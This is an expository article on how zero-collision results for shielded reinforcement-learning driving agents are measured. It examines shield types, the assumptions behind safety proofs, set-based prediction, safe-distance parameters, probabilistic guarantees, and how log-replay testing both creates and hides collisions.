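# How zero-collision claims for shielded driving agents are measured

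## Shielded driving agents and the parts of a zero-collision result

A shielded driving agent combines a learned policy, which proposes the car's next action, with a safety layer called the shield. The shield checks each proposal and blocks or changes any it cannot show to be safe. Researchers add it because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trains most of these policies, does not guarantee safety. A policy that has driven well for a million steps may still steer into another car on the next one. Researchers test the agents mostly in simulation, and many papers report that the shielded agent had no collisions.

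The value of a zero-collision result depends on the test as well as the agent.

### The loop between agent and simulator

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and an observation of the current state (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Over many rounds, the agent learns a policy, a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. For a driving agent, the environment is a traffic simulator.

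Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a typical policy of this kind in the driving simulator CARLA. Its input is 29 numbers, most of which are the positions, speeds and headings of the ego vehicle (the car under test) and four cars around it. Its output is one of five actions: faster, idle, slower, lane left or lane right. At each step, a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by one time step and returns the new positions. This repeats until the episode ends. A collision ends the episode early and incurs a penalty. The 29 numbers come directly from the simulator's records rather than from a camera or radar, so the agent never misjudges where another car is.

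### What the shield does

A shield inside this loop checks actions before the simulator carries them out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes this check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the shield has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function must never return 1 for an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

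The shield has to check more than one step ahead. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a vehicle at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches position 5 without a collision, but from there it will collide within two steps even if it brakes. The shield therefore has to forbid keeping speed at position 3.

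Shields come in three forms, and a lane change shows how they differ. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, closing on a slow lorry, with another car alongside on the left. The policy assigns probability 0.6 to lane left, 0.2 to idle, and 0.1 each to slower and faster. The shield can verify only idle and slower.

- **Masking** removes the unsafe actions before the policy picks. The shield rescales what remains so that it adds up to one, which gives idle two chances in three and slower one in three. Lane left cannot come up.
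- **Replacement** lets the policy pick first. If it picks lane left, the shield finds φ = 0 and substitutes another action, either a random one from the safe set or a fixed fail-safe manoeuvre such as braking behind the lorry. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a gentler version: the policy hands over a ranked list and the shield takes the first safe entry, here idle.
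- **Projection** looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy wanted. Formally, the shield minimises dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1. This needs a meaningful distance between actions, so it suits a policy that outputs a steering angle better than one with five discrete options. If the policy asks for three degrees of left steering, the shield might allow half a degree, the most that keeps the car in its lane.

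In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022), Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues built a projection shield. One of their test cases is very similar to this lane change. The unshielded agent moves over too early and hits the truck beside it, while the shielded agent waits until just in time and reaches its goal.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff paired a masking shield with a separately verified fail-safe controller that takes over when no action passes the check. When a shield instead replaces unsafe actions, the policy may never learn to avoid them, since the shield always steps in. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield therefore has to stay on after training. The resulting collision record is for the policy and the shield together.

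### The 2017 driving example

One of the earliest papers in the field, by Alshiekh and colleagues, includes a small driving test. A car learns to drive clockwise around a block in a square world of 480 by 480 pixels. It moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The policy receives the car's two coordinates and the cosine and sine of its heading, then picks one of eight headings. The car earns a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each anticlockwise step or crash. A crash also triggers a restart.

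The safety specification is to avoid crashing into a wall. The only information the shield needs is which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away. Computing the shield took two seconds. The 60-pixel distance leaves plenty of room to turn, because a car that turns 7.5 degrees every 3 pixels completes a right angle in 12 steps and advances only about 23 pixels towards the wall.

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded car learned faster and "never crashes". Walls were the only obstacles, however. The example has no other cars, cyclists or pedestrians, and the policy's four input numbers don't represent them. The result therefore applies to steering among fixed obstacles and provides no evidence about other road users.

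The experiment closest to traffic in the same paper is a 15-by-9 grid world where a robot must avoid an opponent that circles the centre. The team supplied a precise model of the environment for that shield, so the opponent could do nothing unexpected.

More realistic tests came later, though which came first is open to dispute. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis with experiments in CARLA, claims the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators. Yet Krasowski and colleagues had already listed eighteen provably safe driving studies and marked most of them as using high-fidelity simulators. Whether the thesis was first seems to depend on how one defines "shield" and "realistic".

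### A theorem and a count

Papers on shielded driving often print two statements side by side, and they are easy to run together.

One part of a zero-collision result is a theorem that no collision happens if the car starts in a state that has a verified action and the world behaves as the shield's model allows. Krasowski and colleagues prove this by a short induction. An action is verified (φ = 1) only if every state it could lead to is safe and also has a verified action, so the car can keep taking safe steps until the episode ends.

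A shield's safety guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment, and the agent wins the game whenever the environment does something the model rules out. If a real car brakes harder than the model permits and the ego vehicle runs into it, the proof is still correct despite the collision. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model".

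Some guarantees are weaker than this because they only limit risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that allows any action after which the agent could still keep the risk within a threshold. In their example, a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the threshold is 10 per cent over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

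The other statement is a count of zero collisions in N episodes. It needs no proof, and an agent without a shield can achieve it too. It is also consistent with a true collision rate above zero, and how high that rate could plausibly be depends on N.

Kochdumper and colleagues offer both a theorem and a collision count. The theorem covers a lookahead of 0.8 seconds in the driving experiment, and they state that the basic shield guarantees safety only for that period. In 2,000 traffic scenarios, their agent had ten collisions without the shield and none with it. This count adds evidence beyond the theorem, because a car that is safe for the next 0.8 seconds can still be heading into a position where a collision is unavoidable. In other papers, the evidence supports the word "guarantee" less directly. *LA-RL* (2025) has "safety guarantees" in its subtitle, but the measure it ranks as most vital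 is a success rate in a highway simulator, which is a count.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Some published collision rates come from open-loop testing. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines this as testing in which the policy responds to fixed recorded scenes and its actions have no effect on what comes next. A "collision" in such a test is typically a planned path that overlaps with a recorded road user. In closed-loop testing, the simulator carries out each action, and the policy must continue from the resulting situation.

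*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planner's open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ widely. It scored planners out of 100 in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner trained to predict the human driver's path scored 86 in open loop but between 50 and 54 in closed loop. In one illustrated scenario, its small errors add up until the car leaves the road. A car-following formula more than twenty years old scored 38 in open loop and 76 or 77 in closed loop.

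Newer open-loop benchmarks check for collisions, but that check alone seems a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight planners with published results on both NAVSIM, which judges a single four-second path, and Bench2Drive, which runs whole routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between NAVSIM's collision score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.45. I would not rely on the exact figure, because eight planners are too few to distinguish 0.45 from no correlation, and their collision scores all fell within a narrow range, from 97.8 to 99.5. The driving score also rewards progress, not just safety.

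A shield works by changing what happens next, so it matters whether the shielded model is driving during the test. *GuardAD* (2026) reports a test in which a pedestrian rushes into the lane of a simulated car. Only a human drove the car, crashing in 35 per cent of 20 trials. The researchers scored a driving model offline, on logged observations, and counted a collision if it gave no stop command in the 2.5 seconds before the recorded impact. By this measure, the model's collision rate was 65 per cent without its safety layer and 40 per cent with it. A stop command late in the 2.5 seconds counts as an avoided crash even if the car could not have stopped in time.

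*DriveE2E* (2025) uses log replay, a hybrid of closed-loop and open-loop testing. The ego vehicle drives through a simulated scene while all other road users follow their recorded paths, regardless of what the ego vehicle does. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that strong scores under different protocols are different claims, which seems right for collision counts too.

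### Five choices that fix the count

Even in closed-loop tests, the experimenters make five choices that shape the result: how the other vehicles move, what counts as a collision, which scenarios they sample, how long an episode lasts, and what they compare the agent with.

The way other vehicles move can change a driving score even when the driving being scored stays the same. Dauner and colleagues scored human drivers' recorded paths as if a planner had produced them. The paths scored 94 when the surrounding traffic also followed its recorded paths, but 80 when a car-following formula moved the surrounding vehicles, presumably because the gaps the humans had driven into were no longer there.

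Rules for counting collisions also vary. NAVSIM counts only at-fault collisions, and its extended version, according to Wang and colleagues, waives a penalty whenever the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. Krasowski and colleagues report that researchers often weaken the specification in safety proofs to "legal safety", under which an unavoidable crash caused by someone else is not a violation.

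A zero-collision result also depends on which scenarios are sampled. The unshielded agent crashed in ten of the 2,000 scenarios that Kochdumper and colleagues used. In a random sample of 100 of those scenarios, it would have had no collisions about 60 per cent of the time. Harder scenarios make a safety layer look more useful. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a safety layer to three learned drivers and finds larger gains on unfamiliar routes, where the unprotected drivers collide more often.

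A collision rate per episode means little without the episode length, which affects how much driving was tested. A nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds, so the 1,118 scenarios in the test set that Dauner and colleagues assembled amount to less than five hours of driving.

Whether zero collisions is an achievement depends on the comparison. The most informative comparison is the same policy with the shield switched off, which Kochdumper and colleagues provide. It also helps to know how well an agent would score just by driving timidly. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a language model with no shield drove a simulated highway with 94 per cent success, but it almost never changed lanes and had a speed score of 0.05. A second model drove faster, with a speed score of 0.26, and succeeded 72 per cent of the time.

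A shield can prevent a collision but leave the driving task unfinished. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), where cars try to join a line of connected vehicles, a shield cut collisions almost to zero, but the cars abandoned the attempts that would have ended in collisions. Some of the crashes that *AutoAgent0* prevents likewise end with the car at a standstill because the safety layer found no acceptable way to continue. In Kochdumper and colleagues' tests, the shield did not reduce task completion. Their agent reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios with the shield and 1,907 without it.

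## What a shield's safety proof assumes

The no-collision theorem behind a driving shield usually rests on four conditions.

1. The ego vehicle starts in a safe state, meaning one with at least one verified action.
2. Every other vehicle stays within assumed limits on its motion.
3. Errors in sensing, and in the car's response to its own controls, stay within known bounds.
4. The shield finishes its computation in time.

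*SanDRA* (2025), which puts a shield around a language model that makes driving decisions, limits its guarantee to cases where other road users' behaviour fits "the assumed traffic rules and modeling assumptions".

### Starting state, sensing and computing time

The first condition excludes starts from which a crash may already be unavoidable. Suppose an episode begins with the ego vehicle 5 metres behind another car, both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car ahead brakes fully, and 0.32 seconds later the ego vehicle begins its fail-safe manoeuvre, which is to brake equally hard. Because of the delay, the ego vehicle needs 9.6 metres more than the car ahead to stop. The gap is only 5 metres, so the cars collide.

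Kochdumper and colleagues account for sensing errors by predicting motion from a set of states. If the measured state is x and the error lies in a set V, the shield predicts the motion from every state in x ⊕ V, which is x shifted by each possible error. If the error falls outside V, the true state is outside that set, and the later predictions may miss the real car. Suppose a shield allows for speed errors of up to 0.5 m/s, but another car is 1.5 m/s slower than measured. After two seconds, that car can be 2 metres further back than any position the shield predicted. The shield predicts no region at all for a car that the sensors miss. These problems do not arise when the simulator supplies exact positions, as in the CARLA example.

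The fourth condition matters because traffic keeps moving while the shield computes. Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to allot the computation a fixed time, predict where the car could be when that time runs out, and verify actions from there. If the computation overruns, the car keeps to its last verified plan or starts a fail-safe manoeuvre. In their traffic experiment, the shield replanned every 0.4 seconds and took 0.043 seconds on average to solve its optimisation problem. That average is well within the interval, but it does not show how long the slowest case took. In the 2020 lane-change study from Munich, Krasowski and colleagues report an average of 5.46 seconds per training step with the safety layer on. A simulation can be paused for that long, but a car on the road at 30 m/s would travel 164 metres in that time.

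### Set-based prediction

The condition on other vehicles is the hardest to meet, because the shield has no direct access to their drivers' intentions. A shield can predict each car's most likely path and avoid it, but a collision is then possible whenever a driver does something else. Set-based prediction instead computes every position the other car could reach under the assumed limits.

1. **Apply the motion limits.** Take a car at 30 m/s and assume that it can brake or accelerate by at most 8 m/s². After one second it has travelled between 26 and 34 metres, and after two seconds between 44 and 76 metres. The range is 8 metres wide at first and 32 metres wide a second later, because it grows with the square of time. Steering limits spread the region sideways in the same manner, and the shield adds the size of the car's body.
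2. **Cut away what traffic rules forbid.** SPOT, the prediction tool in both Munich studies, assumes for instance that nobody drives backwards on a highway. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives an example with a no-passing sign, which removes the positions that a car could occupy only by overtaking.
3. **Compute the ego vehicle's region.** The shield turns the proposed action into a path and works out the space that the ego vehicle would cover along it.
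4. **Compare the regions.** The action passes if the ego vehicle's region never meets another vehicle's region in any time interval, and if the ego vehicle ends in a state from which it can remain safe.

In the lane-change study, the paths last up to 2.7 seconds. The shield adds full braking to the end of each path to check that the ego vehicle could still stop safely, but it never follows this braking section. The study's fail-safe controller is an adaptive cruise control.

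For realistic vehicle models, the shield cannot compute the reachable region exactly, so it computes a slightly larger one. This error is safe because it can only make the shield reject more actions. The traffic rules in step 2, by contrast, shrink the region, so a driver who overtakes despite the sign is somewhere the shield has ruled out.

### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

The limits assumed for other cars determine how safe the shield is and how much driving it permits. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to move into a gap between two cars in the next lane. Both travel at 30 m/s, and their centres are 40 metres apart. If each can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², then after two seconds the front car could be as little as 84 metres from the rear car's starting point, while the rear car could have travelled 76 metres. Their centres would then be 8 metres apart. If all three cars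 are 4.5 metres long, the ego vehicle needs at least 9 metres between those centres to fit, so the shield forbids the lane change.

Halving the assumed braking limit to 4 m/s² leaves 24 metres, which is enough room for the ego vehicle. But if the front car brakes at 6 m/s², after two seconds it is 4 metres further back than the limit allows, so the condition on other vehicles is false on this road.

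Krasowski and colleagues describe the same trade-off. The physical bounds must be small enough for the method to be usable but large enough to cover what drivers actually do. Even with the bounds they chose, their agent drove more cautiously than normal drivers in dense traffic, because the predicted regions left it little free space.

Some researchers try to make these regions smaller by learning them from data. *FloCOS* (Dong, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with one penalty for missing part of a car's true position and another for covering too much road. It tests the model on 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recorded driving and counts a prediction as covering a car only if it contains the whole car at every step. This is the right thing to measure, but coverage on recorded cars is a statistic and cannot replace the assumption in a proof.

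Smaller regions can also fail quite often. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) infers a surrounding vehicle's possible motion from its recent behaviour. In simulation, 89 per cent of 1,500 predicted regions were correct. The rate fell from 100 per cent one step ahead to 77 per cent ten steps ahead, and most errors occurred when the vehicle switched manoeuvres. The paper argues that this is not critical because the method updates its predictions before the later steps arrive. That may be good enough for a planner that can revise its plan, but a safety proof over all ten steps needs all ten regions to be correct, which happened at most 77 per cent of the time.

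### The safe-distance formula

A guarantee can depend heavily on one or two numbers. Krasowski and colleagues use this formula for the safe distance between two cars in the same lane:

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2 a_max) + v_f t_react

Here v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l is the speed of the leading car, a_max is the maximum deceleration and t_react is the follower's reaction time. A leader braking at a_max stops after a distance of v_l² / (2 a_max). The follower travels v_f t_react before it starts braking and then needs another v_f² / (2 a_max) to stop. The follower's total distance minus the leader's is the gap the follower must have had at the start.

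The study sets a_max to 11.5 m/s², based on common values for midsize cars, and t_react to 0.32 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, a typical motorway speed, the first term is zero and the safe distance is 30 × 0.32 = 9.6 metres, or about two car lengths. A reaction time of one second would raise it to 30 metres. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the motion of traffic, uses 0.8 seconds on highways, which would give 24 metres.

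The table shows the safe distance for a follower at 30 m/s under different assumptions.

| Reaction time | Maximum deceleration of both cars | Leader also at 30 m/s | Leader stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 s | 11.5 m/s² | 9.6 m | 48.7 m |
| 1 s | 11.5 m/s² | 30.0 m | 69.1 m |
| 0.32 s | 6.5 m/s² | 9.6 m | 78.8 m |
| 1 s | 6.5 m/s² | 30.0 m | 99.2 m |

The deceleration value of 11.5 m/s² is also open to question, because it exceeds 1 g and requires very good grip. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) cites published values of 6.0 and 6.5 m/s² for emergency or maximum braking. The formula assumes that both cars brake equally hard, so at equal speeds the safe distance is 9.6 metres whichever value is used. If the leader brakes at 11.5 m/s² and the follower at only 6.5, the required gap grows to about 40 metres.

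When the ego vehicle is following another car, the 0.32-second reaction time is a computer's, and a computer may well react that fast. After a lane change, however, the study applies the same formula to the car behind the ego vehicle, whose driver on a real road is usually human. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* warns against assuming that every driver will brake fully in an emergency, or brake at all.

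Researchers often call such formulas conservative, but whether they are depends on the parameters. A safe distance of 9.6 metres at 108 km/h, for example, does not look conservative if a person is driving the following car. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, calls the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety conservative and derives a version closer to the physical limit. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a widely used set of driving rules from the company Mobileye.

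### Conformance checking

Conformance checking tests whether the assumed limits cover the real system's measured behaviour. Researchers record the real system, run the model from the same starting state with the same inputs, and check whether every measurement falls inside the region the model predicts. If any measurement falls outside, the limits are too narrow.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define the property that collision avoidance needs, called reachset conformance, as follows:

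Y_k(S_T) ⊆ Y_k(S_M) for every time step k and every test case

S_T is the real system, S_M is the model, and Y_k is the set of outputs, such as positions, that each can produce at step k. If the model cannot reach a collision, neither can the real system. An ordinary model fitted to data does not guarantee this, because fitting minimises the average error without bounding the largest one. Lützow and colleagues add uncertainty to the ordinary model, looking for the smallest uncertainty sets that let it account for every recorded run.

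Kochdumper and colleagues applied conformance checking to a real vehicle, an F1tenth model racing car 51 centimetres long. They recorded the car's motion and used the data to bound two kinds of error. The first was process noise, the difference between how the car should respond to its controls and how it did. For the turning rate, this noise lay between −0.0104 and 0.0132 radians per second, or less than one degree per second. The second was measurement error, with a separate interval for each of the five quantities that describe the car's state. The shield then treated every error within these bounds as possible.

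The team trained the agent in simulation, without the shield, on four maps similar to the test course. On the real car, the agent drove into an obstacle without the shield, but with the shield on, it went around the obstacle and reached its goal.

This is good evidence that a shield can run on real hardware with measured error bounds. But the car's top speed was 0.5 m/s, there were no other drivers to model, and the conformance check covered only the car's own motion and sensors. The simulated traffic experiment in the same paper used process noise from earlier work and relied on SPOT's assumptions about the other cars.

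Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a model of the vehicle itself is often available or can be built from recorded trajectories, whereas other road users are harder to model because their future movements are so uncertain. An engineer can drive the same model car around a room until the data cover most of what it does, but can't measure how hard every driver on a motorway might brake.

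Even for a single machine, a finite number of samples can show conformance only for those samples, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out. Lützow and colleagues bound the probability that the model fails on a new run. Their bound holds for any distribution, provided the new run comes from the same one as the recorded runs. They tested the method on two simulated systems and an industrial robot.

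Few studies seem to measure directly how often real drivers exceed a shield's limits. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) comes close to doing so. It follows IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for the assumptions in automated-driving safety models, and derives motion limits from recordings of road users in four kinds of scenario. These limits have a "credible and measurable rate of occurrence", which presumably means that a few road users exceed them.

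Human drivers in the Munich lane-change study's highway recordings did not always keep the safe distance, even though that distance is short because it is based on a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. A proof which assumed that everyone keeps a safe following distance would therefore have a false premise on an ordinary German motorway. This does not show that the drivers exceeded SPOT's limits on acceleration or braking.

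### Guarantees that hold with some probability

If no practical limit covers everything drivers do, a shield can aim for a weaker guarantee, that the probability of a collision stays below some threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) takes this approach for turns at an unsigned intersection. It explicitly assumes that other drivers "follow a distribution and are not adversarial".

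Their shield predicts that each approaching car will hold its speed. It places a margin around that prediction, made up of 2 metres for detection error and an allowance that grows with time. The team fitted this allowance to observed prediction errors, aiming for six standard deviations. The shield masks any action that would bring the ego vehicle into another car's margin.

The guarantee comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The probability that a car strays at least k standard deviations from its expected path is at most 1/k². Isele and colleagues halve this to 1/(2k²), since an error in one direction is harmless. At six standard deviations, that is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent for each car. Halving is correct if errors are symmetric, but otherwise the one-sided bound is 1/(1 + k²), or 2.7 per cent. For several cars, the probabilities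 add up.

A bound of 1.4 per cent per car is weak for a safety guarantee, and lowering it to one in a million would take a margin of about 707 standard deviations. The test results were much better than the bound, with no collisions recorded in 20,000 simulated training runs. This is probably because Chebyshev's inequality must hold for far stranger distributions than the simulator produces.

Isele and colleagues also give an example in which much of the safety depends on the assumption that the other driver is "not adversarial". The safety margin is 15 metres. Random error in the other car's position has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and its driver is assumed to steer or brake 8 metres away from danger. A violation then requires a random error of 23 metres, nearly 7.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of at most 0.9 per cent. If the driver instead moves 8 metres towards the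 ego vehicle, an error of 7 metres is enough, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 9 per cent.

Conformal prediction, a newer approach, sets the margin from past errors so that it contains the true position with a chosen probability. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) uses it to predict which areas moving objects will occupy, and states that the guarantee holds on average over trajectories, not for any given scene. Coverage of 95 per cent could therefore mean 99 per cent in the easiest nine-tenths of scenes and 59 per cent in the rest. Since collisions tend to happen in difficult scenes, the average may hide low coverage where collisions are most likely.

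Two other shields from 2026 learn how the environment behaves and allow for what they have not yet learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) lets the policy act only if a backup controller could very probably bring the system back to a safe region afterwards. The method allows a small risk at each step and adds these risks up. In a hopping-robot task, 1,000 steps at a risk of 0.0001 each give a proven safety probability of at least 0.90.

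At the end of training, the observed safety probability was 1.000 in all ten tasks, compared with proven bounds of 0.90 to 0.99. The bounds depend on a well-calibrated model, and some violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data. With the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the perfect record in that task is due to the backup controller and provides little evidence about the learned policy.

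*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples what happens after each action and computes a range for the probability of each outcome. The shield then assumes the most dangerous probabilities in those ranges. In the paper's experiments, the ranges contain all the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence.

Estimating probabilities from samples involves a similar trade-off between wide and narrow limits. With few samples, the ranges for the probabilities are wide, and in one version of Pacman they were too wide for any shield to meet the safety requirement. A shield that used only the best estimate of each probability earned high rewards, but it often fell short of the required safety level when samples were few.

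The tests covered games and media streaming. Applying the method to traffic would raise a further difficulty, because sampling cannot prove that an outcome never happens. Unless the researchers already know which outcomes are possible, they have to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, so that enough sampling would reveal it. In traffic, they would have to assume that no dangerous manoeuvre by another driver is rarer than a stated figure.

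## Testing on recorded traffic that cannot react

A shield's proof assumes limits on how other drivers move, so testing the shield against real drivers' movements makes sense. Researchers usually do this with log replay, in which the other vehicles follow paths recorded from real traffic, even when the ego vehicle gets in their way. The tests therefore include some crashes that would not happen on a road and miss others that would.

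### Turning a recording into a test

Several of the Munich studies use highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. It covers two-lane and three-lane roads at six locations and gives each vehicle's position 25 times a second. Krasowski and colleagues turned the recordings into tests in four steps.

1. Choose one recorded vehicle and delete it from the scene.
2. Put the ego vehicle in its place, with the same starting position and speed.
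3. Use the area that the deleted vehicle occupied at the end of the recording as the goal.
4. Let the agent drive while every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. The episode ends when the ego vehicle touches the goal area, collides or runs out of time.

The driver deleted from each recording got from the start to the goal without hitting anyone, so every test has a collision-free solution. The gaps and speeds in the traffic are also real, and nobody has to write a formula for how people drive.

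### The 2020 Munich study

For their lane-change study, Krasowski and colleagues used 5.1 hours of highD traffic, divided into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. They randomly assigned 80 per cent of the scenarios to training and kept the rest for testing. If the scenarios do not overlap, there are about 1,460 of them, including about 290 for testing.

The team trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which bases each decision on the current moment alone, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which also keeps a memory of earlier moments. They trained each type of network once with the shield and once without it, then ran the four agents on the test scenarios.

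| Agent | Collisions | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without shield | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| MLP without shield | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM with shield | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| MLP with shield | 0.0% | 75.4% |

With about 290 tests, the unshielded agents' collision rates would amount to roughly four crashes for one agent and two for the other. The shield prevented these crashes, but the shielded agents missed the goal much more often. A missed goal may only mean that the car was slightly late. If the episode ends when the deleted car's recording ends, an ego vehicle that averages 0.4 m/s less than the human driver will still be about a car length short of the goal.

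The tests also required few lane changes. The recorded drivers averaged 0.1 per scenario, and Krasowski and colleagues note that most scenarios can be solved without one. The zero-collision result is therefore mostly evidence about how safely the agent follows other cars in a lane.

The collision figures also exclude crashes that another vehicle caused, for instance by driving into the back of the ego vehicle. The team removed these scenarios because recorded vehicles cannot respond to the ego vehicle. The 0.0 per cent therefore means that the shielded agents caused no collisions in the remaining scenarios. The results table does not give the number of scenarios removed.

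Krasowski and colleagues then removed the shield from the agents that had trained with it. The LSTM agent collided in 23 per cent of test scenarios and the MLP agent in 27 per cent, which the team attributes to these agents never having experienced a dangerous situation in training. When the team added the shield to agents that had trained without it, those agents caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 per cent of scenarios, as often as the best agent trained with the shield.

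In these results, the shield's measured benefit depends heavily on the baseline. It prevents a collision in about one test in a hundred compared with an agent that learned to drive without a shield, and in about one test in four compared with the same policy with the shield switched off. Most of the collisions with the shield off, however, occur only because the policy learned to rely on it.

### The CommonRoad experiment

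In the 2,000-scenario experiment by Kochdumper and colleagues, the agent trained without the shield and had to learn to avoid crashes by itself. It collided ten times when tested without the shield. With the shield added for the test, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 18 more scenarios. Preventing ten collisions can account for at most ten of those, so the shield must also have helped in at least eight scenarios where the unshielded agent had failed without crashing.

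The scenarios came from CommonRoad, a public database for testing motion planners. Kochdumper and colleagues do not say in their description of the experiment whether the other vehicles were replayed, and their use of CommonRoad does not show this either. According to Lin, Ratzel and Althoff (2023), CommonRoad scenarios can come from recordings or be written by hand, and researchers can connect the database to a traffic simulator for interactive traffic.

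In the one scenario that Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate, the other vehicles almost certainly replay recorded trajectories, and the same is likely true of the other 1,999 scenarios. The illustrated scenario is named DEU_LocationALower-33_16_T-1. In CommonRoad's naming scheme, DEU stands for Germany and T means that the other vehicles have fixed trajectories, while interactive scenarios have an I in that position. "LocationALower" also seems to refer to one carriageway at one of highD's six sites. The paper also mentions no connection to a traffic simulator.

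Kochdumper and colleagues are less clear about which collisions they counted. They write that the unshielded agent "collides with other traffic participants" in ten scenarios, and they mention no exclusion rule. If they counted every contact, their result is stronger than the one from 2020, because no replayed car ran into the back of the shielded agent in 2,000 attempts. If they followed the 2020 practice, their count of zero covers only crashes that the agent caused.

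### Crashes that happen only in replay

Suppose the ego vehicle and a recorded car 30 metres behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle brakes gently at 2 m/s², perhaps because its shield has rejected a lane change, while the recorded car stays at 30 m/s. After t seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres, so it closes after √30 ≈ 5.5 seconds. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to about 19 m/s, and the recorded car hits it at a relative speed of about 11 m/s (40 km/h). A real driver who began braking at the same rate one second after the ego vehicle would still be about 20 metres behind it at that moment.

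The recorded car behind can hit the ego vehicle even if the ego vehicle never brakes. If the ego vehicle drives 2.4 m/s slower than that car, the 30-metre gap between them closes in 12.5 seconds, the length of a scenario in the 2020 study. In a 40-second scenario, a difference of 0.75 m/s (less than 3 km/h) is enough, so longer replay tests are more prone to this kind of crash.

In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) at Lyft's self-driving division measured the effect by testing one learned planner first against replayed traffic and then against traffic controlled by a neural network. They had trained the network on 1,000 hours of driving to respond to the ego vehicle.

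| Error | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness | 32 | 124 |

In replay, 60 of the planner's 66 collisions were other cars hitting the ego vehicle from behind, and nearly all of these disappeared when the other cars could brake. The number of front collisions, which are usually the ego vehicle's fault, did not change.

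Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme figure in *ReactSim-Bench*. They built 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle follows a different path from the recorded one for eight seconds, for example by turning another way, changing lane or slowing down. When they replayed the surrounding traffic, at least one vehicle collided with the ego vehicle in 83 per cent of scenarios.

The team chose paths that would force other drivers to react, so that rate is not typical of replay tests. The comparison with learned traffic is more informative, because the ego vehicle's path stays the same. Zhang and colleagues counted the vehicles that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. There were 0.98 per scenario in replay, compared with 0.14 for the best of six learned traffic models and 0.62 for the worst. The other driver could therefore have avoided most of the crashes in replay.

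False crashes can also make a shield look more useful than it is. Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate a collision between the unshielded agent and a truck. The agent is clearly at fault, but a real truck driver might have braked or moved over. Some of the ten collisions that the shield prevented could have been near misses on a real road.

### Crashes that replay misses

Replay can also make driving easier. The recorded vehicles still leave room for the deleted driver, so that driver's path stays clear for the whole test and nobody speeds up to close the gap. If the car behind slowed to let the deleted driver merge, it slows at the same moment in the test, even if the ego vehicle has not indicated or is nowhere near.

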